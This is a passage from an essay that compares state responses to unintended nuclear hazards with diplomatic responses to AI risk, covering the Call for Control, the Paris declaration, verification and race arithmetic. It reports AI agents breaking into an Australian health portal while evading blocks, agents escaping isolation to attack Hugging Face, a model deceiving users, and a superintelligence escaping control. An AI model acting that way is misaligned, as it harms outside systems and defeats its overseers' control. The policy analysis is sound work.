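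The treaty's signatories also gave up little militarily, because they could keep testing underground. The Americans and the Soviets each eventually carried out more than twice as many tests underground as in the open.

### French tests in the Pacific

France did not sign the treaty, and from 1966 it tested nuclear bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. It knew that fallout would drift across the southern hemisphere but maintained that the amounts were harmless. The doses in Australia and New Zealand were small, well below natural background radiation. Both governments still objected, partly because France was exposing their people without their consent. Because France knew the fallout would spread, this case is closer to indifference than Bravo was.

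In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests. In June the court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory. France refused to appear and went on testing that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test area with a cabinet minister aboard and briefly suspended postal links with France. Peru broke off diplomatic relations.

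France announced in 1974 that it would move its nuclear tests underground. That December, the International Court of Justice ruled that French leaders' public statements were legally binding and that there was no longer a dispute to decide. Resistance then declined, although France was as well armed as before. This decline favours versions of balance-of-threat theory in which accidents count as a threat and a state's care matters, over a version in which only its capacity for disaster counts. Resistance never disappeared, however, and it revived when France began a last series of underground tests in 1995.

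Neither Australia nor New Zealand sought allies against France over its nuclear tests, but New Zealand did not seek them after deliberate French violence either. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. Greenpeace was using the ship to protest against the tests. New Zealand convicted two of the agents, and France settled the dispute with an apology and compensation after mediation by the UN Secretary-General. A small country has few military options against a much larger one on the other side of the world, whatever the larger one intended. The absence of an alliance over the tests is therefore weaker evidence about how states respond to unintended dangers than it first appears.

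New Zealand lost its alliance with the United States over nuclear danger. In 1984 a new government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, which in practice excluded much of the American navy. Two years later the United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand. New Zealanders feared accidents aboard the ships, but they also feared becoming a target in a nuclear war and opposed nuclear weapons in principle. Their government wanted to keep the alliance and did not move towards the Soviet Union. The episode suggests that a friendly state's dangerous technology can badly strain an alliance, mostly when that state insists on bringing the technology into its ally's ports.

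### Kosmos 954

States have also faced unintended dangers from adversaries. On 24 January 1978 a Soviet naval surveillance satellite, Kosmos 954, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The mechanism meant to lift the reactor into a higher orbit at the end of the mission had failed. When the Americans asked in mid-January, Soviet officials admitted that the satellite was out of control, but they did not warn Canada.

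Few people lived in the area, and doctors found no injuries. Canadian and American teams searched for months, which cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

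Canada was already allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, so the accident could hardly have pushed it closer to the West. Comparing the accident with a spying case from the same winter is more informative. In February 1978 Canada expelled or barred thirteen Soviet officials for trying to recruit a spy inside its federal police, a deliberate act that harmed nobody's health. It responded to the accident's radioactive debris by billing the Soviet Union.

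The Soviet Union suspended launches of its reactor-powered satellites for about two years and changed the design so that the reactor core would separate and burn up on re-entry. It had reason to fix the fault, since the satellites were valuable and their reactors might have fallen anywhere, including on Soviet territory. Another of the satellites failed in 1983, and its core came down over the South Atlantic.

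### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The wind carried radioactive material over most of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant over a thousand kilometres away discovered contamination on 28 April. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but the government issued a brief announcement that evening.

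Soviet specialists had known about one of the Chernobyl reactor's worst flaws. In certain conditions, inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase its power. Engineers noticed the effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, then a Soviet republic, but the designers did not correct it elsewhere. An international advisory group at first mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators, then put more weight on the design in 1992. Knowledge of the flaw apparently never reached the operators in a form that would have stopped them, so negligence best describes the Soviet state's failure. Its delay in warning other countries is harder to excuse, because by then senior officials knew about the accident.

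Western governments responded to the 1986 Chernobyl accident mostly with food restrictions and requests for information. The European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and much of Eastern Europe for several weeks. Leaders of the main industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo in early May, urged Moscow to provide the information other countries had asked for. Some governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but none sued. Several paid their own farmers for the losses instead. Britain kept restrictions on some Welsh and Cumbrian sheep until 2012.

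Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, and any countries that might be affected, when and where an accident happened and how much radiation might escape. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The Soviet Union signed, and its scientists had already given an unusually frank account of what went wrong at a conference in Vienna that August. The convention addressed what had most angered foreigners, the Soviet silence after the accident, and placed almost no burden on anyone. It did not make the reactors safer. That work took longer, and Western governments paid for part of it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

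Sweden provides the clearest evidence on alliances. It stayed neutral after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, although it received some of the heaviest fallout outside the Soviet Union and Soviet officials had misled it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended that neutrality, and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, less than three months later. The greater risk of Soviet retaliation during the Cold War might explain some of Sweden's caution in 1986. Even so, no major Swedish party treated the contamination as a reason to reconsider neutrality.

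### Lithuania and the Astravets plant

Lithuania's dispute with Belarus over the Astravets nuclear plant best supports the view that carelessness can become a security issue. Belarus built the plant about 40 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, with a Russian contractor and a Russian loan. It began generating electricity in November 2020. A severe accident there could force Lithuania to evacuate Vilnius.

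Lithuania's complaints about safety had some substance. In 2016 builders let a reactor vessel slip while moving it, and the Belarusian authorities kept quiet until an opposition politician made the incident public. The contractor replaced the vessel. In 2019 the parties to a UN treaty on environmental assessment found that Belarus had failed to justify its choice of site. But European regulators who reviewed the plant in 2018 were broadly positive, although they recommended improvements. The reactors are a modern Russian type, much safer than those at Chernobyl.

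In 2017 the Lithuanian parliament passed a law declaring the nuclear plant Belarus was building at Astravets a threat to national security, the environment and public health. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the plant started up and pressed Latvia and Estonia to do the same. It also bought iodine tablets for people who might be exposed to radiation. In February 2025 the three Baltic states disconnected their grids from the one they had shared with Russia and Belarus since Soviet times, though they had wanted to do so for years before the plant existed.

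States have responded more mildly to worrying reactors in friendly neighbouring countries. Sweden's Barsebäck plant stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, closer to a capital than Astravets is. Danish governments spent decades asking Sweden to close it, and thousands of Danes marched against it, but Denmark kept trading electricity with Sweden. Sweden shut the second reactor in 2005. In 2016 Germany asked Belgium to switch off two reactors whose pressure vessels had thousands of tiny cracks. Belgium refused, and the two governments agreed to share more safety information. The German city of Aachen gave out iodine tablets, much as Lithuania did, but Germany never declared Belgium's reactors a threat to its national security.

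Even friendly states can apply a lot of pressure. Austria threatened to delay the Czech Republic's entry to the European Union over its Temelín plant, and in 2000 protesters blocked border crossings. The EU required Lithuania to close its Ignalina plant, which had Chernobyl-type reactors, as a condition of membership, and helped to pay for the closure. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten Lithuanian voters wanted to keep the plant running longer, though turnout was too low for the result to count. These voters were willing to live near a more dangerous reactor than the ones at Astravets when it belonged to their own country.

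Part of the reason must be that Lithuanians received Ignalina's electricity and income from exporting it. But Astravets electricity was for sale too, and Lithuania refused it. Lithuanian politicians also had a commercial grievance, because they had planned a new plant at Visaginas, which voters rejected in an advisory referendum in 2012. Neither point explains why parliament described Astravets as a threat to national security. The more likely reason is that Belarus was Russia's closest ally, Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, and many Lithuanians saw the plant as a way for Moscow to keep their country dependent on Russian energy.

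### Whether distrust makes the difference

The comparison between Lithuania and Denmark suggests that carelessness provokes a security response mainly when others already distrust the careless state. Finland only partly fits this pattern. It had fought two wars against the Soviet Union, and Russia's Leningrad plant, across the Gulf of Finland, had four reactors of the Chernobyl type. Yet from the early 1990s Finland paid for safety improvements at the plant and kept importing Russian electricity. A Finnish company even ordered a Russian reactor. It cancelled the order in May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the Leningrad reactors were no more dangerous than they had been in January.

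| Danger | Affected state | Relations beforehand | Strongest official response | Alliance changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Japan | Allied | Claim for $7 million, request to move the tests | No |
| French tests | New Zealand | Friendly | Lawsuit and a frigate sent to the test area | No |
| Barsebäck plant | Denmark | Friendly | Requests for closure | No |
| Kosmos 954 | Canada | Hostile | Claim for C$6 million | No |
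| Chernobyl | Sweden | Wary | Demand for information | No |
| Leningrad plant | Finland | Wary | Money for safety improvements | No |
| Astravets plant | Lithuania | Hostile | Law naming a security threat, refusal to buy electricity | No |

Distrust alone is therefore not enough to explain Lithuania's response, since Canada and Finland also distrusted Moscow, yet Canada sent it a bill and Finland funded engineering work. Lithuania's government thought its careless neighbour could also use the danger deliberately, whereas Canada had no reason to suspect that Moscow meant to drop a satellite on the Northwest Territories. A country that buys power from Astravets is exposed both to an accident and to having its supply cut off, and an alliance could have done little about the accident.

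Distrust also affects how governments interpret ambiguous evidence. When Belarus concealed the damaged vessel, it gave Lithuanians another reason not to trust it with anything. A state that causes harm can also be suspicious of the people it harmed. After Bravo, the American embassy asked Japan whether the injured fishermen had Communist connections or listened to Communist radio stations, and the Japanese found no evidence of either. If the United States could suspect citizens of an ally who were caught in the fallout, it would probably be more suspicious of a rival that complained about American AI.

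These cases fit Walt's original theory fairly well. Governments kept or changed their allies according to what they thought other states intended, and treated unintended dangers as matters for lawyers, engineers and diplomats. But the table would look much the same if a state's carelessness affected only the demands other governments made of it, and never their alliances. The effects of carelessness and suspected hostility are also hard to separate in Lithuania, which faced both at once.

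### Larger harms and costlier remedies

Seven cases, all nuclear and mostly famous, cannot establish a rule. People remember these dangers because somebody protested, so a list that included leaking pipelines and forgotten reactor faults would probably show even weaker responses. Other cases might show stronger ones. China's slow disclosure of Covid-19 hardened opinion against it in many countries. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in 2020, China restricted Australian barley and wine, and the following year Australia joined a new security pact with Britain and the United States. The pact had more to do with China's navy than with the virus, but the quarrel over the virus probably worsened relations.

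The harms were also much smaller than those researchers fear from AI. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, and a study by UN agencies and the governments most affected projected up to 4,000 later deaths among the most heavily exposed. None of the seven dangers threatened to destroy a foreign state. Governments that accepted compensation for spoiled tuna might act very differently if they thought a neighbour's experiment could kill their whole population. The record doesn't show how great a danger would have to be to change their response, or whether any danger would.

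The states responsible could usually remove the danger without giving up much. France and the superpowers moved their tests underground, and the Soviet Union redesigned a satellite. They refused remedies that required a larger sacrifice. The American military rejected Nehru's proposed standstill on nuclear tests in 1954 because the United States might have lost its lead, and nine years later the nuclear powers accepted a ban only in a form that let them keep developing weapons. A pause in frontier AI development is much more like the standstill than the treaty, since it would require the leading state to give up some of the advantage it is racing for.

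Fallout was also easy to detect. Swedish workers discovered the Chernobyl accident from contamination on their shoes, and Japanese inspectors could check fish with a Geiger counter, so the responsible governments could not deny the danger for long. A careless AI laboratory leaves no such trace until something goes wrong. The AI equivalent of moving nuclear tests underground would be to run dangerous experiments in isolation. OpenAI thought it was doing that in July 2026, but its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

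## Joint rules and diplomatic pressure on a careless leader

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website about three weeks before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia's government has tried to change how AI companies behave through a planned domestic law and joint statements with other countries. Australia is an American ally, and none of its companies builds frontier AI, so it was never likely to form a coalition against the United States or catch up with it in AI.

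### Coordination against a hazard

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidents, and that early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. The United States was balancing against the Soviet Union in almost every other way, but here it helped make the Soviet arsenal safer without making it weaker.

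Governments that coordinate against a hazard target a practice rather than a state. A rule against testing hacking agents on the open internet would apply equally in Toronto and San Francisco. The leading state could not join an alliance against itself, but it could sign such a rule, which would work much better with its participation.

An alliance succeeds when the threatening state can no longer harm its members or no longer dares to, but coordination against a hazard can succeed while leaving the leader as powerful as before, as long as the leader changes its conduct. The leader might even gain power if foreigners trust its products more.

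Soft balancing uses the same tools as coordination, but like military balancing, it aims to hinder a powerful state. A government that demands safety tests on American AI models could be coordinating or soft balancing. It is coordinating if it would stop pressing the United States once the tests were in place.

The aims are hard to separate in practice because most precautions slow down the company that takes them, which shortens the leader's lead. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that scholars were too quick to see soft balancing in disputes that had ordinary explanations, such as economic interest. A government can likewise have many reasons for regulating American AI companies that are unrelated to American power.

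### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards OpenAI builds into its public models, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read some program files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

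The direct harm was slight. The portal held spending statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But the agent kept looking for ways around the blocks it met. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept no for an answer", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). ABC News described the break-in as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

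OpenAI had a record of the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The first delay reflects poor monitoring, since OpenAI found the break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review billions of past runs. OpenAI then chose to wait. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that it wanted to give the government a full account. OpenAI had been much quicker to tell Hugging Face in July, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner.

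When OpenAI did give notice, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff first looked at it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email. The government's arrangements added to the delay, though by much less than OpenAI did. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Australian officials had noticed the break-in themselves.

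Albanese disclosed it in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). The transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), mentions a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. By then it was clear that the incidents had also affected the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

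### Whom Australia blamed

Albanese blamed the company. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern" and complained about the delay and the form of the notice. *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) reports his threat, and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) adds that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

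None of Albanese's reported criticism was directed at the American government. The International Law Commission's articles on cross-border harm might have let him argue that Washington had failed in its duty to regulate, if they cover AI at all. But American agencies were victims too, since OpenAI's agents had tried to breach the US Department of Education's website and had copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation. When hacks of American government sites came to light, Albanese used them to argue for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

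The government began by ordering its departments in late September to review the security of outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that Altman did not appear.

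On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by several government agencies. Ministers also announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly.

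So far these are only plans. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government should "consider" making incident reports mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review contains no reporting rule or start date. Albanese was firmer in person, saying that companies would have to report. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says that the government intends to put its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

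Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually require intent to gain unauthorised access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had that intent. One of the recommendations would close this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, which makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them.

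Such a law would punish carelessness without requiring prosecutors to prove that anyone meant to harm Australia. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia also had a dispute with American AI companies over money rather than safety, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect. It had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models, and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. There was little disagreement about incident reports. Both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

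### The Call for Control

On 21 September, two days before Albanese's disclosure, a group of leaders brought together by Finland and Norway, including Albanese, published the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the timeline in the released documents, Albanese's office had just learned of the Medicare break-in, but most of the other leaders presumably had not. They were more likely reacting to the Hugging Face incident and similar ones that AI companies had disclosed over the summer.

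The signatories want mandatory testing of models before companies deploy them, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

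A capability threshold is a level of ability that the parties agree in advance is a reason to act. It might be an AI system's ability to break into well-defended networks unaided, or to do the research needed to build its successor. The Call does not propose specific thresholds, and it would not give the institution power to stop a project. Its main use would be to make governments meet before an accident.

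The first list had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list grew later. Of the 20 countries, 12 have defence treaties with the United States. They are Australia and eleven NATO members, including Germany, Canada and Türkiye. The rest include Singapore, Kenya and Kazakhstan, as well as South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the list.

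The signatories do not look like an anti-American coalition, and the text does not name a country or a company. Its requests for testing and incident reports fit a fear of accidents better than a fear of American domination, although the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. They also insisted that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI, which probably mattered more to Kenya than to Germany.

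Some campaigners thought this was far too little. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical measures. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt the most dangerous kinds of development. He also urged countries to exclude from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

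### The American refusal and the Paris declaration

The next day at the UN General Assembly, according to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. ABC News reported that Trump was also still calling fears about AI a "hoax". If he means it, he is closer to the sincere optimist than to the reckless leader.

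The American companies instead called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents when Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September.

The third step came in November, when governments and companies signed a declaration together in Paris. Two of the most prominent rivals of those three companies were absent.

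The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories on 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google and Meta were not among the companies. Five of the six governments had been among the first to sign the Call. Australia was not on the Paris list, and the declaration remained open to others.

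The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, explicitly including loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If that means the authorities where a company builds its models, the American companies promised little, because Washington has set few standards, but the commitment is substantial if it means the authorities wherever they do business.

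Walt's theory is about states and has no obvious place for a company that makes promises to foreign governments while its own government stays out. This is less of a problem for coordination against a hazard, because the company controls the dangerous practice. Its commitment could be more useful than Washington's if Washington does not intend to enforce anything. But a company can also drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead.

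### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been willing to discuss AI with China. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (14 September 2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month.

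The November summit in Shenzhen added little that outsiders can check. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

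Models of technology races suggest why the United States would negotiate with China but not with Norway. China can offer to slow a rival programme, which makes it easier for the United States to slow its own, while Norway has no such programme. Countries outside the race that share the danger have the strongest interest in an agreement, but they have the least to offer in return.

A deal between the two leading states could still help everyone by reducing the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could also leave other countries as exposed as before. For example, human control over military decisions would not have stopped an AI agent that was researching health statistics, and a message from Washington to Beijing would not have reached Services Australia.

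### Balancing, soft balancing or rule-making

| Effort in 2026 | Governments | Main content | Force by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Testing, incident reports, a possible international institution | Political statement |
| US-China dialogue, announced in September | United States and China | Talks and a channel for incidents | No published guardrails |
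| Paris declaration, 9 November | Six at first, with ten companies | Shared evaluations, compliance with national standards | Voluntary commitments |
| Australian plan, 10 November | Australia | Regulator, penalties, mandatory reporting | Legislation due in 2027 |

These efforts are attempts at rule-making, mostly at an early stage, and not balancing in Walt's original sense. The governments involved have not pooled their military strength, and none of the measures would weaken the American armed forces or any alliance. Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when parties endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration when they carry out a joint task. By that standard the Call is coordination, and the Paris repository will be collaboration if it is built.

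A sceptical American official could still call joint testing rules soft balancing. The strongest models are American, so most of the cost of testing would fall on American companies, while Norway would give up almost nothing. A rule that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would also help China catch up. Governments can require Chinese products to meet the same standards, but an open-weight model is much harder to keep out of a market than a subscription service.

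The official would be right about some of the effects, but the signatures are poor evidence that these countries aim to weaken the United States. Most of the first signatories rely on American protection, and Estonia and Latvia in particular have good reason to want the United States to stay strong. The Australian plan also sets a standard companies can meet. An American company that tests its models, gives evaluators access and reports incidents would owe no penalty, however far ahead it was.

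### What binding rules would need

The Australian government learned about the Medicare break-in because OpenAI told it. A binding rule would need another source of information, or it would punish only the companies that admitted breaking it. This is the problem of verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised.

Checking the size of a training run is probably the easier part. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system for this. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against those records. Somebody would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

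Sampling works well because a large training run occupies many chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of the registered chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one chip used in the run. Sampling registered chips would not detect a run on unregistered ones.

But the Medicare break-in had little to do with the size of a training run. OpenAI had given an internal agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and a count of chips would not have revealed that. To verify that a laboratory is careful, inspectors would need to know how it runs its tests. OpenAI says it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead, and that its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity. Evaluators inside the company could check both claims by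 inspecting network logs or by planting a misbehaving agent and timing the response, but governments abroad have to trust OpenAI.

Inspection also carries risks for the company and the country that permit it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rivals cooperate on AI safety, the joint work may advance dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or let a hostile participant do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Testing whether a model could help make biological weapons is an awkward subject for cooperation because the test itself involves sensitive knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification methods and shared protocols may suit rivals better.

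During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements. The later Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors. An AI treaty could similarly let a laboratory inspect the software that inspectors plan to use. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia left the following year, so a good method of verification does not guarantee that the parties will stay in a treaty.

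Joint rules also need people who can check compliance. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate serious incidents. Smaller countries would have even more trouble finding them, which may be why the Call's signatories wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation. A shared institution could employ one team for all of these countries, but its members would have to agree on what counts as crossing a threshold, who decides, and what a company must do while they deliberate.

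### Market access as leverage

The signatories can set conditions for doing business with their citizens, although they cannot order an American company to do anything in California. In the worked example of a leader choosing between a slow and a hurried path to superintelligence, hurrying was worth 5 more to the leader than slowing down. Suppose that a leader caught hurrying would lose access to a group of foreign markets, which it values at 10. If hurrying were certain to be detected, the leader would slow down. If the chance of detection were below 50 percent, the expected loss would be less than 5 and the leader would hurry.

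False accusations weaken the threat further. If inspectors wrongly accused a careful leader 20 percent of the time, that leader would also expect to lose 2, and the chance of detecting a hurried leader would have to be above 70 percent for the threat to work. Leverage and verification can therefore substitute for each other up to a point, and a coalition with small markets needs much better inspectors than one with large markets.

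The European Commission matters most here, because its president signed the Call and it already has a law to enforce. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to withdraw a model from the market. Australia is a smaller market, but AI companies want to build data centres there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the break-in intensified scrutiny of data centre approvals.

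A rule that covers only products on sale would miss what companies do in their laboratories. It would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which was not a product. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users. Withholding a model protects customers, but the company can still run it internally. To cover internal use as well, governments would have to make market access depend on how a company behaves in its laboratories. American drug regulators similarly inspect foreign factories and can refuse imports from any that will not let them in.

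The United States has also used its market to change safety rules worldwide. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls. Few shipowners could afford to give up American trade, and in 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar international rule.

AI companies might resist less than shipowners did. A test that every seller must pass reduces the disadvantage a company faces when it takes precautions its competitors don't. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have been so willing to accept reporting laws. The test would matter less to a company that expected superintelligence to be worth far more than its foreign sales.

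American retaliation could be the larger obstacle. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Canada has since signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, neither of which costs American companies any money. The Netherlands, which also signed both, has more leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines depend on American components. If the Dutch government withheld the machines from the chipmakers supplying American laboratories, it would risk Washington cutting off the parts, and it would struggle to convince anyone that it only wanted safety tests.

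## Building a rival programme or attacking the leader's

A government that cannot change a careless leading state's behaviour through rules or trade can respond more forcefully by building its own advanced AI, a form of internal balancing, or by threatening or attacking the leader's programme to stop it. Either might make sense against a state bent on conquest, but both could increase the danger if it comes from an accident in a hurried laboratory.

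### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term security dilemma in 1950 for the way a state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. A border fort causes little alarm because it cannot move, but a tank can defend a town or capture one. If attacking is easier and defensive weapons look like offensive ones, even countries that want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race.

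Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, though others doubt this. AI capabilities are also hard to assess, because governments can't count them as they count planes or missiles, and their estimates are often wrong. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about telling programmes apart, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is probably true of a secret government compound, but a commercial model that leads the world at programming is also likely to be good at AI research.

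China might speed up its AI programme only to avoid being at the mercy of an American one, but Washington could not be sure of that, so it would hurry as well. Provoking a rival in this way might be worthwhile against a would-be conqueror. Britain's rearmament in the 1930s may have alarmed Berlin, but Hitler was planning a war anyway, so Britain lost little by it. If China fears American haste, though, speeding up its own programme would make the United States hurry more.

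### Two chances of disaster

Suppose the leader's programme has a 5 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and another state starts a second programme with the same risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither programme causes a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so the total risk rises to 9.75 percent. If competition then makes each side cut corners until its own risk is 10 percent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. About a third of the increase from 5 to 19 percent comes from the second programme's existence, and the rest from cutting corners.

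Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. If several powers do this, they write, the result is "global Russian roulette". By contrast, they note, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 5 percent risk is more than 16,000 times that limit.

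| Programmes and their risks | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe | Chance if only the first system to arrive matters |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, both at 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Two, both hurrying, at 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Leader at 5%, careful second at 1% | 5.95% | 3% |
| Leader hurrying at 10%, careful second at 1% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

The right-hand column, which gives the two programmes equal chances of being first, applies if the first superintelligence prevents any others, whether its owners stop them or it escapes and does so itself. Only the winner's risk then counts, so a second programme of equal care adds no risk, and a more careful one lowers the risk because it sometimes wins. Haste doubles the risk in both columns.

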